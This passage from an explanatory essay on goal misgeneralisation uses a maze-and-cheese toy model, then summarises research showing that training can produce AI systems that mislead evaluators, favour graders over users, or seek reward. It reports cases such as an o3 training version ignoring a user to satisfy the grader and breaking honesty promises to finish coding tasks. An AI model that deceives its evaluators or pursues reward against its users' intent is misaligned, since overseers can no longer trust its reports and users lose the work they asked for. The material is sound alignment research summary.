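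The prudent approach doesn't require the agent to be told which goal is intended, but it works only when the agent can satisfy both. Take the three-by-three maze where the cheese is two steps from the mouse, the corner is four steps away and γ is 0.9. Going straight to the cheese earns 0.9 on one candidate goal and nothing on the other, an average of 0.45. Visiting the corner first and then fetching the cheese averages 0.66, so a prudent mouse takes the detour and has a regret of 0.31 on the intended goal. Its regret would be much higher if it stayed in the corner. If the mouse could reach only one of the two places, maximizing the average would lead it to the nearer one, even if that was the corner.

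### Asking an expert

An agent can also ask an expert what to do when it meets an unfamiliar situation. Suppose that 10% of the levels in use are distinguishing, and that a corner-seeking mouse loses a full point in each of them and 0.05 points each time it asks for help. If it never asks, its average loss is 0.1 points per level. If it asks in 90% of the distinguishing levels and, by mistake, in 10% of the ambiguous ones, its average loss falls to about 0.02, including the penalty for asking. If it asks in only 20% of the distinguishing levels, the loss is still about 0.09.

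The benefit therefore depends on whether the mouse recognises the levels where it needs help, and goal misgeneralisation makes this hard. A mouse that learned to ignore the cheese may respond to a maze the same way wherever the cheese is. Its network would then be as confident in a distinguishing level as in an ambiguous one, so low confidence would be a poor signal of when to ask for help. A separate program could compare each maze with the training mazes and detect cheese in a new square. But it would also flag unusual wall patterns, which don't matter, so the expert would have to answer many needless questions.

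When the mouse asks also matters. If it asks only after reaching the empty corner, it has already lost time. In the dish task, asking after touching the dish would be too late, because the touch ends the episode.

The expert's answers can also become training data. Like labels, they teach the mouse the right action without it having to find that action by accident. The expert effectively raises α after deployment, but only for the kinds of level that trigger a question.

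### When rare levels have the wrong reward

Suppose the mouse trains in the open maze, but in a fraction m of the distinguishing levels the program rewards the corner instead of the cheese. Ignoring discounting, a mouse that always goes to the cheese averages 1 − m in distinguishing levels, and one that always goes to the corner averages m. Over all training levels, the cheese-seeking mouse therefore earns more by

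α (1 − 2m).

A few random errors make little difference. With an α of 1%, the advantage is 0.01 without errors and 0.009 when 5% of the distinguishing levels have the wrong reward. When 40% do, the advantage falls to 0.002, so in the threshold model the designer needs five times as many distinguishing levels to rule out the corner as they would without errors. At 50% the advantage disappears, and above 50% each added distinguishing level favours the corner.

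Selecting levels by regret can greatly increase the effect of a few reward errors. With an α of 1% and an m of 5%, one training level in 2,000 has the wrong reward. Under domain randomisation, a mouse that ignores these errors loses only 0.0005 of average return. Under level replay, the errors do no harm at first, because the corner-seeking mouse has high regret in the correctly rewarded levels and none in the others, so replay chooses the correctly rewarded ones. But once the mouse reliably fetches the cheese, its measured regret is near zero in those levels and close to 1 in the wrongly rewarded ones, so replay prioritises the wrongly rewarded levels.

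A standard replay run evaluates about 3.1 million new levels, of which about 1,550 could have the wrong reward. If all of these ended up in the buffer of 4,096 levels, they would fill 38% of it, more than 750 times their original share. Replay would sample them more often than their share of the buffer because they rank highest. ACCEL could create more of them by making edited copies, if the edits left the cause of the wrong reward in place.

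How the mouse responds depends on whether it can recognise the wrong levels. If they have something visible in common, such as cheese in the bottom row, the mouse can learn to fetch the cheese except when it is in the bottom row. It would then have no regret on the training reward but would fail in every such level at deployment.

If the wrong levels look exactly like correct ones, the mouse must go to the cheese with the same probability, p, in both. Its regret is 1 − p in the correct levels and p in the wrong ones, and an ideal adversary can always choose the type of level with the larger regret. The mouse therefore does best when p is one half, which means it misses the cheese half the time however rare the errors are. If 5% of levels had these errors, exact optimisation under domain randomisation would produce a mouse that always goes to the cheese.

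Practical adversaries are much weaker than the ideal one, and the maze experiments all used correct rewards, so nobody knows how large this effect would be. A designer could reduce the risk by inspecting the levels that still have high regret late in training, which will include both real blind spots and levels with a faulty reward.

The difference between random and recognisable errors also matters for AI systems that answer questions. Friedl and colleagues study systems that earn reward when their answer matches the verdict of a human or automated evaluator. If the evaluator misjudges 5% of computer programs at random, its most likely verdict on any program is still the true one, so the best strategy is to report what is probably true. But if the evaluator is wrong about 60% of very long programs, a system earns more reward on those programs by giving the answer it expects the evaluator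 to prefer, even though it believes that answer is false.

Friedl and colleagues call such mistakes learnable, meaning that the most likely verdict, given what the system can observe, differs from the most likely truth. They prove that if an evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, every system that maximises the training reward is dishonest. This holds for almost all environments of the kind they model, in which an answer affects only the system's reward.

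### When every training reward is correct

Correct feedback removes the incentive to lie in training, but it may not determine what the system does elsewhere. This is because of what Friedl and colleagues call goal-environment ambiguity, where the training objective U and some other goal Ũ have the same best policies under every distribution available for training. The two goals diverge substantially if, under some other distribution, every policy that is best for Ũ does very badly on U. This definition gives no threshold for "very badly", whereas a C-distinguishing level has an explicit one.

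Friedl and colleagues call an agent robustly capable if it has an optimal policy for each distribution. They prove that when the environment is ambiguous between U and a substantially divergent Ũ, a method that may produce any agent robustly capable in training may produce one that misgeneralises. Their proof uses an agent that pursues Ũ perfectly under every distribution, including those outside training. Its policies in training are optimal for Ũ and, because of the ambiguity, also for U, so the method may produce this agent. Under the distribution where the goals diverge, it still pursues Ũ and does very badly on U. The argument resembles the threshold model with α at zero.

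The main theorem applies this lemma to honesty. Friedl and colleagues count an answer as honest if the system itself considers it the most probable. For example, a developer might train a system to judge whether code is correct, using a human engineer's verdicts. In training, the engineer is always right, so "report the truth" and "predict the engineer's verdict" earn the same reward. Later the system sees code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice. An honest system that had detected the flaw would report it, but an "evaluation simulator", which predicts the engineer's verdict, would call the code correct. The theorem shows that a training method with no preference between robustly capable agents may produce the simulator, even though every verdict in training was correct.

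When the reward comes from the engineer's own judgement, no training example can both distinguish honesty from simulation and reward honesty. Adding harder code to the training data doesn't change this. If the engineer judges the code correctly, the example is still ambiguous, and if the engineer misses a flaw, the example distinguishes the two goals but rewards simulation.

The developers could avoid relying on this engineer by planting bugs themselves and rewarding the system according to their own records. A system that predicted only the engineer's verdict would then lose reward, but one that predicted the whole grading process, including the hidden records, would not. Better evaluation helps by reducing the number of situations where the two kinds of system differ, but it doesn't remove the ambiguity in the rest. Friedl and colleagues doubt that developers could ever observe every fact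 they want to ask about.

The theorem shows that rewarding behaviour cannot guarantee honesty if the method is indifferent between capable agents and the evaluator can be wrong somewhere outside training. It does not give a probability that the simulator will appear. Real training has inductive biases, and if honest answering is simpler to learn than modelling an evaluator, training might produce honest systems nearly every time. In the Bayesian account, ambiguous data strengthens a preference for the simpler goal, but the theorem does not determine which goal is simpler.

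The theorem also does not cover methods that look at more than behaviour. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, to give feedback on what the system believes, which could in principle distinguish two systems that give identical answers. The model also makes the simplifying assumption that the developers and the system describe the world with the same variables.

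### The goal of earning reward

The evaluation simulator is one example of a system that pursues whatever its training process rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what is rewarded by its grader, the process that scores its outputs. Earning a lot of reward is not enough to meet this definition. The corner-seeking mouse earns plenty in training, but its network contains no information about a grader, so it is not a reward-seeker.

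Varied levels remove narrow proxies. A mouse that goes to the corner loses reward when the cheese is elsewhere, and one that goes to the dish loses reward when the dish is moved away from the cheese. But a system that knew how its training worked and did whatever earned reward would fetch the cheese in all these levels, so no correctly rewarded level could penalise it. Højmark and colleagues therefore argue that expanding the training distribution, the usual remedy for a proxy, may fail against such a system.

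If the reward is wrong, reward-seeking even has an advantage over the intended goal. Højmark and colleagues give an example in which a user asked a late training version of OpenAI's o3 for an odd number, while data attached to the request indicated that the grader rewarded even ones. The model disregarded the user and went with the grader. This is a distinguishing level with the wrong reward, and training on it would strengthen the unwanted goal. (The researchers picked this transcript as an illustration, so it gives no idea of how often this happens.)

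Training might also favour reward-seeking. According to Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, this is a natural hypothesis because the goal is simple and requires no unnecessary reasoning about means and ends. A model that sought reward only as a means to another goal would have to work out that connection each time. The same two properties make a family of related goals plausible, so a test for one version of reward-seeking could miss others.

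More varied training might strengthen this tendency. If a fixed amount of training is divided evenly among 100 kinds of task, the agent practices a rule that suits only one kind in 1% of episodes, but it practices working out what the grader checks in all of them. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, multiplying training diversity by a roughly constant factor offsets each tenfold reduction in the initial probability of reward-seeking.

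Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a more general framework, trait selection decomposition, which measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common in a model. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking. Van der Weij and colleagues checked it against measurements from several reinforcement learning set-ups and models.

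But "do what the user intends" also works across environments, at least wherever the reward is correct. Variety in the environments gives both this strategy and reward-seeking an advantage over narrow rules, but doesn't by itself favour reward-seeking over the intended goal. Which gains more may depend on how likely each is at the start and how often the rewards are faulty.

### Measuring reward-seeking

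Since a reward-seeker and a model with the intended goal can behave identically in training, Højmark and colleagues change what the model believes about its grader and test whether the model then behaves differently. They fine-tune one copy of the model on invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, in which the grader prefers one coding style and users prefer another. A second copy gets documents with the preferences swapped. Each copy trains on about 20 million tokens, half about the grader and half about users.

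If f is a feature of the code and R is how often the model uses it, the basic measure is

R(grader prefers f, users do not) − R(users prefer f, grader does not).

A positive difference means the model follows the grader. The researchers usually convert both rates to log-odds, log(R / (1 − R)), before subtracting, because a rate already near 0% or 100% has little room to move.

The swap avoids a problem that ruined simpler tests. When the documents described only one party's preference, models applied it to the other parties too. One model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style, concluded that the leadership must want to comply, and adopted the style. Models can't make that inference when the two parties' preferences directly conflict.

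Putting the preferences in the prompt would have been easier, but the models can recognise such a prompt as a test. One model chose the users' preference because it expected graders to reward that choice. The researchers also checked their method on versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, that they had trained to please the grader, the users or the leadership. The method correctly identified which party each version had learned to please on short Python tasks.

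They then applied it to several stages of a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run for o3 that included no safety training. The code features were neutral style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the models sided with the grader more strongly as training went on, although the trend varied between sets. Their choices changed little in conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as users against leadership, which suggests that the later models had not simply become more responsive to the documents in general.

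In another experiment, the model had to either keep a promise to be honest or break it to finish a coding task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In log-odds, the gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. The late model already broke the promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so believing that the grader rewarded finishing the task changed its behavior little. Believing that the grader rewarded honesty made it break the promise much less often, even though the leadership now wanted the opposite. At the early stage, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original rate. The researchers suspect that reading so much text about honesty made the model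 more honest, whatever the grader rewarded.

Explicitly training gpt-oss-120b to cheat on coding tests also raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

These results come from coding tasks, and a model might seek reward there but not in ordinary conversation. Højmark and colleagues also can't rule out that the sets of documents differed in some other way that favoured the grader. The o3 results come from a single training run, so they can't show which part of training caused the increase. They also don't separate the effect of more varied tasks from that of more training.

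Reinforcement learning does not always increase reward-seeking. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the o3 study on Olmo 3, an open language model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Reward-seeking did not increase. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in too many ways for the comparison to show why.

If a model does learn to seek reward, penalising the resulting bad behaviour may not stop it from seeking reward. A model that breaks a promise because it expects a reward could learn from the penalty that graders punish broken promises in that kind of task. It would then behave well in similar tests, but elsewhere it would still do whatever it expected to earn reward.
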